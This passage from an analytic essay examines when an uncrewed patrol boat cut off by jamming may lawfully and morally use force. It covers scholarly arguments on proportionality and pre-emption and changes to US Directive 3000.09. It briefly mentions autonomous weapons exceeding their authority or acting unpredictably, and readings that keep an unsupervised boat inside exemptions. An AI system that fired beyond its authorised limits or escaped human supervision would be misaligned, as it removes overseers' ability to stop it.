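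Heather Roff, a scholar of autonomous weapons, relies on a similar comparison. Leys objects to it because domestic criminal law does not govern fighting between states. As an example, he notes that the laws of war permit some killing by mistake, which he says domestic law does not. The example is weak, because domestic law often excuses a reasonable mistake. His general point holds in wartime, when an army may kill enemy soldiers to keep a bridge or a fuel depot. In a peacetime crisis, the patrol boat's owners have no such right, and the comparison with the car thief is much closer.

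According to Arkin and colleagues, the philosopher Robert Sparrow argues that someone must be responsible for a possible war crime, and that it would be unjust to hold the officer who sent out a fully autonomous robot responsible. They reply that the officer can knowingly accept responsibility through the tick-box procedure described above. Whether or not this answers Sparrow's objection, the problem will seldom arise with a boat that shoots only at missiles, because it will seldom kill anyone.

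In *When Robots Rule the Waves?* (2016), Sparrow and George Lucas discuss whether to think of an armed robot vessel as a ship or as a weapon. Self-defence seems more natural for a ship. Navies have always defended their ships, but nobody thinks that a torpedo has a right to defend itself, or that a sailor may shoot a fisherman to stop him from hauling up a mine. The patrol boat is closer to the torpedo in the respect that matters most here, even though it looks like a ship, because navies defend ships partly for the sake of the people in them and the patrol boat has nobody aboard.

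### Roff's argument about proportionality

Roff (2015) extends the point about property into an argument about whole wars. Donovan Phillips (2021), in *The Automation of Authority*, quotes the argument at length before rejecting it. Roff is writing about proportionality in the decision to go to war, and she uses the philosopher Thomas Hurka's account, which says that a state may not go to war if the expected harm would be excessive compared with the good. Only benefits connected with the just cause count as good, but every kind of harm counts. For example, a state may not justify a war by predicting that it will lift the economy, but expected damage to the economy counts against the war.

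Roff imagines a state that faces an unjust attack and uses autonomous weapons as its first line of defence. The attacker first hits machines, so at that point the defender has suffered only property damage, and Roff thinks it neither legal nor moral to respond to that with lethal force. She anticipates the obvious reply that the state is defending its territory and independence rather than its machines. Phillips finds this reply convincing.

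This argument is convincing for a robot tank on a border. It is much weaker for the patrol boat, which is in international waters, where its owners have no territory to lose. They could say they are defending their freedom to sail there. That is a real interest, but losing one empty boat does not end that freedom, and defending it seems a weak reason to kill six people.

Roff then argues that the reply about territory works only if we consider a single round of fighting. Once we count later rounds as well, she argues, the harm done by using autonomous weapons outweighs the good, partly because these weapons make a peaceful settlement less likely. She cites the American use of drones in Iraq, Pakistan and Yemen, which she says bred animosity and helped terrorist groups to recruit. She also argues that other states would arm themselves in the same way, and war would become easier to start.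 Leys reports a related claim from the same article, that a state losing robots instead of soldiers is less likely to stop fighting.

Phillips answers both of these reasons, drawing on unpublished work by Duncan MacIntosh. He responds to the worry about an arms race by arguing that states go to war too readily when they fail to picture the consequences or lack policies to restrain them, whatever weapons they own. He adds that states are supposed to fight only as a last resort, and he expects the stable democracies that can build these weapons to supervise them closely. He responds to the worry about animosity by arguing that every military advantage causes resentment, and that wars against armed groups are already so one-sided that autonomous weapons might not add much more resentment.

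Phillips answers Roff better on animosity than on the arms race. Roff's evidence of animosity comes from remotely piloted aircraft that hunted people on land, and it is hard to learn much from that about a boat defending itself at sea. Still, her argument doesn't require the resentment to be justified. If it prolongs a war, it is a harm and belongs in the calculation. On the arms race, Roff is predicting what states will do, so a rule of last resort answers her only if states follow it, and Russia is developing these weapons too.

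Leys makes a different kind of objection, that Roff's philosophical test of proportionality is broader than the legal one. Following the Israeli lawyer Yoram Dinstein, he takes the legal test to compare the force each side used and the resulting casualties and damage. It does not count every foreseeable consequence of escalation, and states do not in practice keep reassessing proportionality throughout a war. Roff might therefore be right about the ethics without showing that anyone had broken the law.

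But Leys accepts one part of her argument. If two autonomous aircraft fight each other far from any people, the side claiming self-defence can cite only damaged property. He concludes that if an attack threatens only a machine and firing back would endanger people, the law of proportionality may require the machine to hold its fire. He admits other experts may disagree.

The narrower test is not always more lenient. Suppose the gunner on the approaching craft is already shooting at the patrol boat, and only return fire can stop him. Dinstein's comparison weighs no casualties on the boat's side against a possible six on the other, so the return fire looks excessive. The Sanremo handbook limits force to what the defence needs, and by that standard the same fire might be proportionate. Lawyers who agree that Roff is using the wrong test could still disagree about whether the boat's return fire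 is proportionate.

### When more than the vehicle is at stake

These arguments assume that only the vehicle is in danger. If the patrol boat is guarding a troop transport a mile behind it, an attack on the boat may be the start of an attack on the transport. Arkin and colleagues allow for this by letting a robot defend soldiers. Leys, who would have swarms of autonomous weapons accept the first hit, makes an exception where human life is at risk. Both exceptions are consistent with the premise about property, because the force is used to protect people and the robot's survival is only a means to that end.

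It is harder to decide how closely people must depend on the vehicle. Almost every military vehicle eventually helps to save somebody's life, so a loose exception would cover almost all of them. Suppose the boat is clearing mines from a channel that a ferry will use tomorrow. The ferry's passengers depend on the boat in a sense, but the ferry, unlike the transport, can wait in port until another boat has done the work. A reasonable test is whether people would come to harm before anyone could warn them or send a replacement.

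A boat without a link cannot reliably apply even this test, since the transport may have turned back an hour ago. So the exception should probably cover only people the boat's sensors can detect, or people its owners were sure would still be there.

Capture raises a different problem, because what an enemy learns from the boat's codes and sensors could later lead to deaths. But killing the boarders is rarely the only way to keep a secret. The boat can erase its codes and software, and its owners can leave their most sensitive equipment off vehicles they expect to lose. Canning assumes that his robots will use commercial equipment, from which a captor would learn less. Secrets in the hardware, such as the shape of an antenna, are harder to protect because the boat cannot erase them.

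The boarders would also get a machine gun and several missiles, which they could use against people. That danger is a better reason for concern than the price of the boat, and it is a reason to build weapons that lock themselves and are hard to make work again. It might also justify force against boarders who were about to fire on people nearby, but that case falls under the exception for human life.

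The most awkward objection is that an enemy who knows the boat will not fire can sink or board it without risk. The incidents with the glider and the drones are only weak evidence that unanswered losses invite more attacks, but the worry is reasonable. A partial reply is that the boat's owners can still respond later, once they know what happened and have had time to think, by demanding compensation or sending an escort with the next boat. That threat is a weaker deterrent than a machine gun, and it will not stop some attackers.

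Shooting the boarders might deter others, but killing six people partly to influence somebody else is harder to defend than stopping an attack on a person. The owners could also keep their rule secret, so that no attacker could count on the boat holding its fire. But innocent captains couldn't count on it either, and a captain who thinks an empty boat may fire at him has more reason to fire first.

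The objection is weaker for cheap boats than for expensive ones. An owner with fifty small boats can lose a few and carry on. A navy that has put a very expensive sensor on a single uncrewed ship may be unable to accept the risk of following Arkin's advice, in which case it might do better to send an escort or put the sensor on a crewed ship.

### Defences that need not kill

The patrol boat can do a lot to defend itself short of killing anyone. Running away is the easiest defence to justify, because it hurts nobody even if the approaching craft turns out to be harmless. The software needs only a rule about distance and speed, and doesn't have to assess the crew's intentions. But if patrol boats flee from every fast approach, an enemy could chase them off their stations and clear a whole strait just by driving at them. Fleeing also fails against a craft doing forty knots unless the patrol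 boat is faster.

A boat that can't get away can still warn people. Canning wants his robots to be able to talk to the enemy, and gives the example of a long-range loudspeaker, which would still work if the boat's radio were jammed. A recorded voice could tell another vessel's crew that the boat has nobody aboard and has lost contact with its operators, but a hostile crew would hear this too, which is also the drawback of a lost-control signal. Canning's slides also include a stronger measure, Active Denial, which projects a beam that heats the skin painfully. He would use it to separate people from their weapons. People on land can step out of the beam, but someone steering a small craft at speed may lose control of it or go overboard, so the device is not reliably non-lethal at sea.

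The boat could also jam the craft's radar or release chaff to confuse a missile. Neither would work against a gunner aiming by eye. The other crew may also take jamming for the start of an attack, so it makes more sense once a missile is on its way than as a precaution.

Shooting down the missile is still the best of the forceful defences, provided the software doesn't mistake a crewed aircraft for a missile, as the Patriot's did. A boat could reduce that danger by firing only at objects too small or too fast to carry a person, though it would then hold fire on some slow missiles. It would also need a field of fire that kept stray rounds away from other ships.

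If these defences fail, the boat can make itself worthless to whoever takes it by erasing its codes, locking its weapons and shutting down its engine. It should erase the codes as soon as capture looks likely, because after a false alarm its owners only have to load them again. As a last step it can sink itself, but it should do so only before boarders arrive, because flooding the hull while they are below deck may kill them, just as firing its machine gun would.

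None of these measures reliably stops machine-gun fire at close range. The boat can't shoot bullets out of the air, and armour thick enough to stop them would slow it down. Canning's robot may fire at the gun because the gunner has fired first, but Arkin's does so only if someone has given it an obligation to. If nobody's life depends on the boat, the argument about property is a good reason not to give it that obligation. The boat would then sink with its codes erased, and its owners could replace it.

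## When the law would let a machine fire first

Whether the law allows killing people to save an empty boat is a separate question from whether it is moral. In 2020, Leys examined when the law would let an autonomous weapon fire first in a crisis. He found only two earlier papers that dealt with the legal question in any depth: Roff's article on proportionality and *Machine Learning, Artificial Intelligence, and the Use of Force by States* (Deeks, Lubell and Murray, 2018). One of his main examples is the Harpy, an Israeli drone that hunts radars.

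### A pilot, a Harpy and a radar lock

According to Leys, a fighter pilot may shoot first when a missile battery's radar locks on to the aircraft. He quotes Yoram Dinstein's reason, that an armed attack "may be deemed to be in progress". Leys then considers the same case with a Harpy instead of a pilot. He doesn't deny that the Harpy could have the same justification, but he worries that nobody could prove afterwards that the radar had locked on.

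The Harpy is a poor stand-in for the pilot, however. The pilot shoots to save himself and his aircraft, whereas a Harpy destroys itself when it attacks, so it can only be defending someone or something else. Leys gives a better version of the example later in his article, where the Harpy strikes to prevent a missile launch against civilians. Protecting civilians is a much stronger reason for firing first than protecting a drone.

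The patrol boat's situation is more like the pilot's, since the boat could shoot and survive. But a radar lock on the boat would be weak evidence that an attack had begun. In 1987 the Iraqi jet's radar locked on to the Stark for several seconds, about five minutes before the jet launched a missile. The Iraqi pilot could have flown home during those minutes, and probably nobody would have called the lock an attack.

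### Whether any force before an attack is lawful

Dinstein offers only limited support for letting machines fire first, because he thinks Article 51 excludes "a preventive use of force". He accepts only what he calls interceptive self-defence, which begins when the enemy has "committed itself to an armed attack in an ostensibly irrevocable way". Kleczkowska (2023), in *Autonomous Weapons and the Right to Self-Defence*, quotes an earlier edition of his book, where he says the act is complete once someone presses the button or pulls the trigger, and the impact is "a mere technicality".

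By this test the patrol boat may respond to a missile in flight, but not to a gun that is only pointing at it, because the gunner can still change his mind. A radar lock does not seem to count either, unless the crew has already decided to launch and is locking on to carry out that decision.

Leys leaves this dispute open and assumes that a state may strike first if it meets the Caroline formula or something close to it, which he says is the view of most experts and the American foreign-policy establishment. He quotes the lawyer Thomas Franck, who thought it absurd that states should have to await "a first, perhaps decisive, military strike". This is a good argument for a country facing invasion, but it gives little support for letting the patrol boat fire first, since the loss of one empty boat would not be decisive.

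Leys also relies on the International Court of Justice's 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons, which left open whether a state could use them if its survival were at stake. He argues that speed sets nuclear weapons apart, that autonomous weapons are also fast, and that the Court's reasoning therefore applies to them too. This is one of his weaker arguments, because the Court was writing about the survival of a state, which does not depend on a patrol boat, and the speed of the boat's software does not change that.

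Whether a state may lawfully use force against an imminent attack is still an open question. The strict reading of Article 51 may be a minority view, but Kleczkowska names several scholars who hold it, including Tom Ruys, Olivier Corten and Antonio Cassese. Roscini (2026), in *Assessing the Role of AI in Determining the Necessity and Proportionality*, also describes the issue as still debated. He says that if such a right exists, the attack must be unavoidable and so close that there is no time to try anything else.

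The dispute over firing first concerns a state's right of self-defence, and it is just as uncertain whether unit self-defence covers a boat without a crew. A navy can't resolve either dispute by itself, but it can avoid most of the legal risk by setting the boat to respond only to an attack that has begun.

Webster's phrase "no moment for deliberation" fits software badly. A computer can compare thousands of options before a gunner can react, so in a literal sense it nearly always has time to deliberate. Kleczkowska quotes a more useful reading from a 2005 paper by Elizabeth Wilmshurst, who says there must be no time for peaceful measures that have a reasonable chance of stopping the attack. On this reading, the boat must lack the time to turn away or sound a warning, which depends on its engine and how far off the craft is, and the computer's speed is irrelevant.

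### Turning necessity into software

A machine that fires first has to judge whether force is necessary. Roscini doubts that engineers can write a test for this. He quotes Deeks and colleagues on how hard it would be to turn "contested and malleable concepts such as necessity and proportionality" into a series of yes-or-no decisions. Whether a state had a reasonable alternative to force depends on circumstances that nobody can list beforehand.

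This objection applies more strongly to a government's algorithms than to a boat's. Deeks and colleagues discuss algorithms that would inform a state's decision to use force. These would have to account for troop movements, politics within and between states, economic interests and human psychology. The boat's software has less to assess. It can measure whether the boat is faster than the other craft, how much room the boat has to turn, and how long ago it gave a warning, but not whether the crew means to fire, and a pre-emptive shot depends on that above all.

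Machine learning, in which software finds patterns in past examples, may not help a vehicle judge when the law would let it fire first. Roscini notes that relatively few armed attacks have occurred since 1945. He quotes Deeks and colleagues, who add that the circumstances vary so much that comparisons "may be irrelevant". A navy could record thousands of approaches to its own vessels, but most would be harmless, so the software would have few attacks to learn from.

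*AI and the Prohibition on the Use of Force* describes AI as "brittle", meaning prone to unexpected behaviour in unfamiliar surroundings. An operator who notices a vehicle behaving oddly can normally take over. Jamming prevents the operator from doing so, and may also be what makes the surroundings unfamiliar.

Proportionality raises a related problem. The International Court of Justice seemed to use Dinstein's comparison of force and damage in the Oil Platforms case. It found that the destruction of two Iranian frigates and several other vessels and aircraft was out of proportion to the mining of one American warship, which had not sunk and had lost none of its crew. But Roscini reports that mainstream scholars ask whether the response exceeds what the defence requires, and treat the numbers only as evidence. That test would be harder to program than Dinstein's, since software could count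 ships and casualties fairly well.

Roscini discusses a 2022 article by Francis Grimal and Michael Pollard, who suggest that if AI can foresee attacks better than people can, lawyers should expand the idea of imminence to match. A state might then be able to remove a foreign leader who its software predicted would attack sooner or later. Roscini replies that this treats a probability as a certainty, and that international politics has far more variables than a game of chess. He adds that an earlier warning leaves more time for peaceful alternatives. If the patrol boat's software could recognise an attack two minutes before a sailor could, the boat would have two more minutes to get away, which would make an early shot less necessary.

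### Whether a person has to be able to stop it

Kleczkowska thinks machines should not strike first. She considers it indisputable that they may intercept missiles, because that is a response to an attack already under way. But she argues that engineers cannot foresee every situation in which a first strike might seem justified, and that it is unclear how a machine could judge a proportionate response with no attack to compare it with. She would let machines assess threats but have a person authorise any first strike. If the link is down, nobody can give that authorisation, so on her view the patrol boat must not fire first.

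Roscini is stricter still in requiring that a person be able to interrupt any AI that a state allows to decide to use force in self-defence. Officials might need to stop it because they discover an error or find a peaceful solution, or because the Security Council takes effective measures, which would suspend the state's right to go on defending itself. A boat without a link can't meet this condition even when it fires in reply to an attack. It could use a loudspeaker to meet another of his conditions, that the system should normally demand an end to the attack before using force.

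Kleczkowska puts less weight on interruption. She argues that the legality of an autonomous weapon depends mainly on how people program it and when they switch it on, and that control during the operation can do little to correct earlier bad decisions. She seems right about a fight that lasts thirty seconds, because no official could learn enough in that time to intervene usefully, and the Security Council could not convene. Roscini's condition matters more for a boat that stays at sea for weeks, because its owners may settle the dispute in that time and have no way to contact the boat.

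### Proving that there was an attack

A state that claims self-defence must prove the facts behind the claim, as the International Court of Justice held in the Oil Platforms case. Leys does not expect autonomous weapons to make this harder in most cases, and their sensors may make it easier. The exception is an expendable weapon that is not in constant contact with its owners. If a Harpy dives on a radar because it detected a lock, and no other unit recorded the signals, the dive destroys the evidence for the lock, and Israel could not prove that the strike was justified even if it was.

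The patrol boat is in a better position because firing its weapons doesn't destroy it. If it later sinks, its records are lost unless it carries a recorder that floats free. The boat would have to leave this recorder intact when it erased its codes, and the data would need protection against tampering because the enemy might find the recorder first. Even then, the other side could dismiss a record that only the boat's owners could verify.

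Leys also expects autonomous weapons to change what the state has to prove. A court could ask whether an attack was really happening, whether the state believed it was, or whether that belief was reasonable. The law already leans towards the first question. In the Oil Platforms case, the Court called the requirement of necessity "strict and objective", though some scholars think parts of the test still leave room for the state's own judgement.

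Leys thinks machines will reduce that room because nobody can question them. An investigator can ask a soldier whether she saw a gun pointing at her, fired by accident or received faulty orders. With complicated AI, even the engineers may be unable to explain fully why it fired. A court would have to ignore the machine's reasons and look at what the other side was doing. He welcomes this because fewer states could excuse themselves by pleading an honest belief, and all would have a reason to make their weapons record as much as possible.

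Leys's premise is true of only some software. Roscini distinguishes systems that always give the same output for the same input from those that may not. Investigators could test the first kind, as they could not test a frightened sailor, by feeding it the recorded data to see whether it fires again, then changing one signal at a time to find out which one mattered. The people who wrote and approved the firing rule could also explain it. Leys's argument does hold for software whose behaviour nobody can trace, which is a good reason not to let such software decide when to kill.

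The objective test is also hardest to apply when the machine fires first. If the boat sinks the craft before its crew has fired, no one can know whether the crew would have fired. A court could only judge from the signs visible at the time whether an attack was imminent, which comes close to asking what a reasonable observer would have believed. If the boat waits until the craft launches a missile, the boat's owners can prove the launch. The burden of proof therefore favours waiting, especially for a vehicle working alone, where there may be no other witnesses.

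### Mistakes, and states that disown them

Leys argues that in international law a reasonable mistake does not turn an unlawful attack into self-defence. He follows a 1991 article by David Linnan, who found little support in precedent or scholarship for a plea of mistaken self-defence. Leys reasons that force must be necessary to respond to an armed attack, and that it can't be necessary if no attack has occurred. If the patrol boat sinks a harmless craft, the state of the boat's owners is responsible, even if the radar picture was convincing.

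Taken literally, this reasoning would rule out every pre-emptive strike, including those Leys accepts, because no armed attack has yet occurred when a state strikes first, even if it is right about the enemy's plans. He needs to say that there was neither an attack nor an imminent one. With that correction the conclusion holds, and it applies especially to machines. Leys cites Stephanie Carvin's argument that accidents are inevitable in systems as complex and tightly connected as autonomous weapons. A navy that sends out enough boats with permission to fire first should therefore expect to be in the wrong eventually.

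A government in that position might blame a technical fault, which Leys thinks has some value because it lets both sides back down without looking weak at home. After Iran shot down the Global Hawk, Trump offered a similar excuse on Iran's behalf, suggesting that somebody "loose and stupid" had done it by mistake. Rebecca Crootof has proposed a more formal arrangement, "war torts", under which a state would pay compensation for harm done by its autonomous weapons. Leys would extend this to mistaken self-defence, so that the state could pay without accepting moral blame.

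A state could order an attack and then blame the software. Losing the link makes that excuse easier to use, because there would be no record of an order and the operators could truthfully say they were out of contact. The excuse should carry little weight unless the state hands over the vehicle's data and the rule the vehicle was following.

A bolder government might deny that the shot was its own act. Leys says it could argue that the manufacturer was to blame, that somebody had hacked or deceived the weapon, or that the weapon had exceeded its authority. The last claim would be hard to check because militaries like to keep the limits of that authority secret. Leys says only that states would have an interest in making these arguments, not that the arguments are correct.

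They look weak for a vehicle that is merely out of contact. In *Military Artificial Intelligence and the Principle of Distinction* (2022), Magda Pacholska proposes treating fully autonomous weapons much like organs of the state that fields them, so that their actions count as the state's own. She means machine-learning weapons that can change their own rules of operation, which she doubts anyone will field. She sees no special problem of state responsibility for existing military AI, according to the Asser Institute's *New publication Military artificial intelligence and the principle of distinction* (2022).

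Kleczkowska would also attribute a machine's first strike to the state in most cases. She allows an excuse only for a fatal mistake or an unforeseen collapse of the system that supplies the machine with data. The first excuse is hard to reconcile with Leys's view that mistake is no defence. The second would not help the owners of the patrol boat, because they foresaw that it could lose its link, chose what it would do then, and sent it to sea anyway. They would have a better case if an enemy had taken control of the boat and fired its gun, since the shot would then be the enemy's act.

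Leys also suggests that if the patrol boat fires without an order, the craft's government may have no right of national self-defence, because the boat's shot may not be an "armed attack". In the Nicaragua case, the International Court of Justice held that a state can commit an armed attack by sending armed bands, but not merely by supplying weapons to others. If an autonomous boat is a weapon and not a fighter, its shots might not count as an armed attack either.

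That seems a strained reading of the case. A state that supplies weapons to rebels lets the rebels decide whether to use them, whereas the boat's owners placed the weapon themselves and set the rule for firing it. Leys admits the result invites scepticism and suggests courts could look at the amount of damage instead. They could also treat a small clash as a border incident, which would make the boat's state responsible but give the other state no right to go to war over it. The six people in the craft should still be allowed to shoot back, since their own right of self-defence doesn't depend on whether the boat's shot was an armed attack on their state.

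### Absorbing the first blow

To prevent an autonomous weapon from starting a war, Leys proposes rules in three areas, beginning with swarms. A swarm is a group of small machines that coordinate with one another and can keep working after losing some members. In his example, a swarm of drones is patrolling a disputed border when a missile radar locks on to it. The drones calculate that a missile will destroy between 5% and 10% of them. They may dodge, but they may not fire at the missile or its launcher until the missile has exploded. They must also wait if a child points what looks like a rocket launcher at them. A human pilot would face a terrible choice there, but the swarm has no lives at stake on its own side. The drones may fire earlier only to protect people.

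According to Leys, waiting prevents the swarm from starting a fight by mistake, produces evidence of a real attack, and lets the swarm match its response to the actual damage. It also gives people more time to take control.

The extra time for human control helps a vehicle without a link only if the link comes back. The other advantages remain if the vehicle survives, but a lone patrol boat may not, because the first hit it takes could destroy it. Leys wrote the rule for swarms because they can lose members and still function, so applying it to the boat means accepting that the boat may never fire. His reasons for restraint support that result anyway, since he makes the exception for human life on the ground that robots are worth less than people.

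The rule is too strict about missiles, since shooting down a real one hurts nobody and a recording of the launch would be reasonable evidence of an attack. But it may be too lenient in allowing the swarm, once the missile has exploded, to fire back at a launcher that probably has a crew, even though the swarm has lost only machines. That is hard to reconcile with Leys's own argument that proportionality may forbid endangering people to protect a machine.

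### War settings that expire

Leys's rules on command and control deal with vehicles that lack information about whether a war is still going on. He would give them a "jus ad bellum switch", named after the Latin term for the law on starting wars. A very basic backup radio, too slow to steer the vehicle, would signal whether hostilities were continuing. The vehicle could attack enemy forces under the law of war while hostilities continued, but after they ended it could fire only when the Caroline formula allowed.

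His example is an uncrewed submarine that can still receive very low frequency radio after its owners' satellites have gone. He hopes that such a vehicle could also report an attack to its owners, but that would need different equipment, because very low frequency transmitters require enormous aerials on shore. He acknowledges that the switch may also be open to hacking. A message that war has begun should need much stronger proof of origin than a message that peace has come, because a false report of war could lead the submarine to sink a ship in peacetime, while a false report of peace would make it too passive.

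Leys proposes an "auto-off" timer for when even the backup radio fails. The submarine would leave its wartime setting after a fixed period, say 72 hours, unless its owners had confirmed that hostilities were continuing. Despite the name, the weapons stay on and the submarine may still fire in self-defence. If the two sides agree a ceasefire one hour after the last confirmation, the submarine can go on hunting ships for another 71 hours. A shorter timer reduces this delay but makes it easier for an enemy to force the submarine out of its wartime setting by jamming it. Leys accepts that risk because wrongly holding fire is lawful and the alternative, wrongly firing, may restart a war.

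This is probably his most useful proposal for isolated vehicles, since it is designed to work when they cannot receive signals. It solves the forgotten mine in the shipping lane better than anything else he suggests. But it does much less for the patrol boat, which is in a crisis and not a war. The timer would return the boat to the setting it is already in, and its software would still have to decide whether an approaching craft meets the Caroline formula.

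### The orange box

The last proposal, the "orange box" rule, is named after the colour of an aircraft's flight recorder. Before firing in pre-emptive self-defence, a weapon would have to preserve all its data about the decision. Before striking a radar, for example, a Harpy would send as much of this data as it could to a friendly system. Investigators could then check whether the radar had been on the roof of the school. Leys accepts that they might not fully understand the software's reasoning, and claims only that the data would be of some use.

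He also expects the rule to help against hacking. Other weapons could learn from an attack on one of them, and nearby weapons could detect when the data it sent didn't match its observed behaviour. A state could also use the data to prove that it had lost control of a weapon.

Nearly all of this depends on a working link. Leys says most autonomous weapons will belong to a network, so sending the data should be fairly simple. A jammed boat can't send anything and has no neighbouring vehicles to check on it. It can only store the data on board, which would be of no use on a Harpy. If the rule requires a weapon to send its data before firing, an isolated vehicle may never fire first.

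Leys does not draw that conclusion, but it would be sensible for a vehicle protecting only itself. It would be too strict if people were about to die. A boat that could stop an attack on a troop transport should not have to let it happen because it can't send a file. In that case, a recorder on board would have to be enough.

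## What the United States directive on autonomy in weapons allows

The American armed forces have a written policy on weapons that choose their own targets, Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in November 2012 and replaced with a new version in January 2023. Anyone building the patrol boat for the United States Navy would have to comply with it, whereas no military has to follow the rules Leys proposed.

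The directive classifies weapons mainly by who selects the target. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected, while an autonomous weapon can select its own. An autonomous weapon counts as operator-supervised if its design lets operators stop it in time. Three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development and again before fielding, unless its intended use is exempt.

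None of this gives anybody permission to fire. Commanders who use these weapons still have to obey the law of war and their rules of engagement. The directive also doesn't apply to unarmed vehicles, such as the glider that China took. It doesn't apply to mines either, so it may do nothing about the forgotten mine in the shipping lane.

### The missing sentence about lost links

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012) required engineers to design semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned platforms so that, if communications failed or degraded, the weapons would not select and engage targets that an authorised operator had not already selected. A drone whose operator had selected a particular tank could still hit that tank after its communications were jammed, but it could not look for another.

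The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) omits this sentence and has no direct replacement for it, though much of the rule still applies indirectly. A semi-autonomous weapon is still one intended to engage only what an operator has selected, but such weapons are now exempt only if they have no mode intended for autonomous operation. If engineers give the boat's gun a setting that lets it pick targets once the link drops, the gun has an autonomous mode and loses the exemption.

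The two versions treat accidents differently. The old sentence was a design requirement, so a drone that picked a new target after losing its link breached it even if nobody meant it to. The new test depends on what the weapon is "intended" to do. Such an accident now comes under a general duty to minimise failures, and the 2023 glossary defines minimising them as reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while still meeting the mission's objectives.

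But the old lost-link rule was not absolute. It was a condition on one of the exemptions, and the 2012 text also let senior officials approve weapons that fell outside the exemptions. Someone who wanted a drone to choose its own targets after losing contact could have asked for approval then, as now. Paul Scharre, who led the group that drafted the 2012 directive, went through the new text paragraph by paragraph in *NOTEWORTHY* (2023) and did not mention the rule's deletion, though he was commenting only on the changes he thought most significant. Garamone (2023), in the department's own announcement, *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive*, wrote that the core of the directive was unchanged, which is roughly right for the lost-link rule.

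Both versions also let a vehicle without a link attack a target that its operator chose earlier. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* gives the example of Operation Spiderweb, in which Ukrainian drones struck airfields deep inside Russia in June 2025. Operators selected the final target groups, but each drone could correct its course after losing the radio signal, pick out its target with onboard vision and detonate on impact. If the patrol boat's operator had selected the approaching craft just before the jamming started, the boat could fire at it afterwards and still count as semi-autonomous. The earlier selection would be a poor reason to fire, however, because the craft might have turned away since.

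### The new exemption for uncrewed vehicles

The 2012 directive's exemption for automatic defences covered only places and platforms with people in them, such as bases and ships. A supervised autonomous weapon could defend these against time-critical attacks, which leave too little time for an operator to approve each shot, or saturation attacks, which use many weapons at once to overwhelm the defence. It could not select humans as targets. The 2023 directive keeps this exemption and adds one for defending "operationally deployed remotely piloted or autonomous vehicles and/or vessels". The new exemption also requires an operator to supervise the weapon and allows only materiel targets.

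| Use of the weapon | 2012 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous weapon on an uncrewed vehicle | Exempt if it selects no new targets after losing its link | Exempt if it has no autonomous mode |
| Supervised defence of crewed platforms and staffed bases | Exempt, for time-critical or saturation attacks | Exempt, for the same attacks |
| Supervised defence of uncrewed vehicles | Senior review | Exempt |
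| Non-lethal, non-kinetic force against materiel, such as jamming | Exempt | Exempt |

Scharre notes that the old directive required senior approval before anyone could put a supervised autonomous weapon on an uncrewed vehicle, and that the new one does not. Michael Horowitz, then a Pentagon official, told Breaking Defense that the new directive "doesn't change the approval requirements", but he was explaining, correctly, that senior officials still make the decisions. The new directive does change which decisions need their approval.

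Scharre also points out that the new exemption omits the words about intercepting "attempted time-critical or saturation attacks". A crewed ship's weapon is exempt if it is for stopping an attack that has begun, but an uncrewed boat's only has to be for "defending" the boat, which could include shooting at a radar or a drone before any attack. This may be an oversight, although the directive's flow chart draws the same distinction. Either way, the crewed ship should have the looser rule, because only it has a crew to protect.

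### Whether the exemption survives jamming

The new exemption covers operator-supervised weapons, but the jammed patrol boat has no operator who can supervise it. Whether the boat loses the exemption depends on how one reads the definition of an operator-supervised weapon, which is one "designed to provide operators with the ability to intervene and terminate engagements" before the damage becomes unacceptable.

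To keep the boat exempt, a navy lawyer could stress the word "designed". Engineers built the boat with a link and a way to stop its weapons, and jamming doesn't change the design. Department officials also have to document, before development and again before fielding, that a weapon's intended use fits an exemption, so on this reading nobody needs to revisit the question when the link drops.

However, the definition also requires that operators be able to intervene "including in the event of a weapon system failure", and the glossary lists communications degradation and jamming among the causes of failure. If operators can stop a boat only while the radio works, they cannot intervene in such a failure. A boat could reasonably meet the definition if it stops firing when it loses contact, but not if it keeps choosing targets.

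This stricter reading seems better because the exemptions depend on how a weapon is "intended to be used", and a navy that expects jamming and sets its boat to keep fighting through it intends the boat to be used without supervision. The directive also requires senior commanders to ensure that nobody uses or modifies a weapon in a way that falls outside the exemptions without specific approval. So a commander who sends an exempt boat into waters where he expects jamming should set its weapons to stop when contact ends, or get approval first.

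The exemption never covered the unsupervised setting, so strictly speaking it does not lapse during the mission. The result for the boat's owners is much the same, because their simpler route to approval does not cover the boat when it is alone, only while an operator could defend it anyway.

On a crewed ship, the operator sits a few metres from the weapon, so jamming can't separate them. Scharre explains that the 2012 version of the directive kept people and supervised weapons together so that somebody could shut the weapon down by hand if it malfunctioned. The 2023 version allows them to be apart, and supervision then depends on a network that an enemy can attack.

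To get round this, the navy could have a nearby crewed ship supervise the boat over a short-range link that is harder to jam than a satellite link, since the definition does not specify where the operator must be. It could also rely on the exemption for non-lethal, non-kinetic force against materiel targets, which requires no supervision. The 2012 text gives some forms of electronic attack as an example. A boat on its own could therefore try to jam an incoming missile's seeker without senior review, though it could not shoot the missile down.

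### What senior review involves

A boat that falls outside the exemptions can still get approval to shoot, but American policy requires a review. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) stresses that, contrary to some news reports, the policy does not prohibit lethal autonomous weapons.

Before formal development, the under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all approve the weapon. Before fielding, the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment takes the place of the one for research. They check, among other things, that:

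- commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of ...";
- the weapon finishes its engagements within a time and an area that match their intentions, and otherwise breaks off or asks an operator;
- the design and the plan for using it account for risks to anyone or anything that is not a target;
- lawyers have reviewed it.

Exempt weapons must also break off an engagement or ask an operator if they can't finish it within their limits. A boat that has lost its link can't ask, so it has to break off.

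According to the Congressional Research Service, "appropriate" human judgment means human involvement in the broader decisions about how, when, where and why to use a weapon. A person does not have to approve each shot. Reviewers could therefore approve a boat that fights alone if they thought its limits were tight enough. They would have to review it again if a later change to its algorithms, targets or expected countermeasures took it outside what they had approved. A boat approved on the assumption that its link would hold would probably need a new review before a mission under heavy jamming.

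The list of checks does not include the risk of starting a war, which is a serious omission for a boat on patrol in a crisis. The reviewers could consider that risk under the heading of commanders' intentions, but they are not required to.

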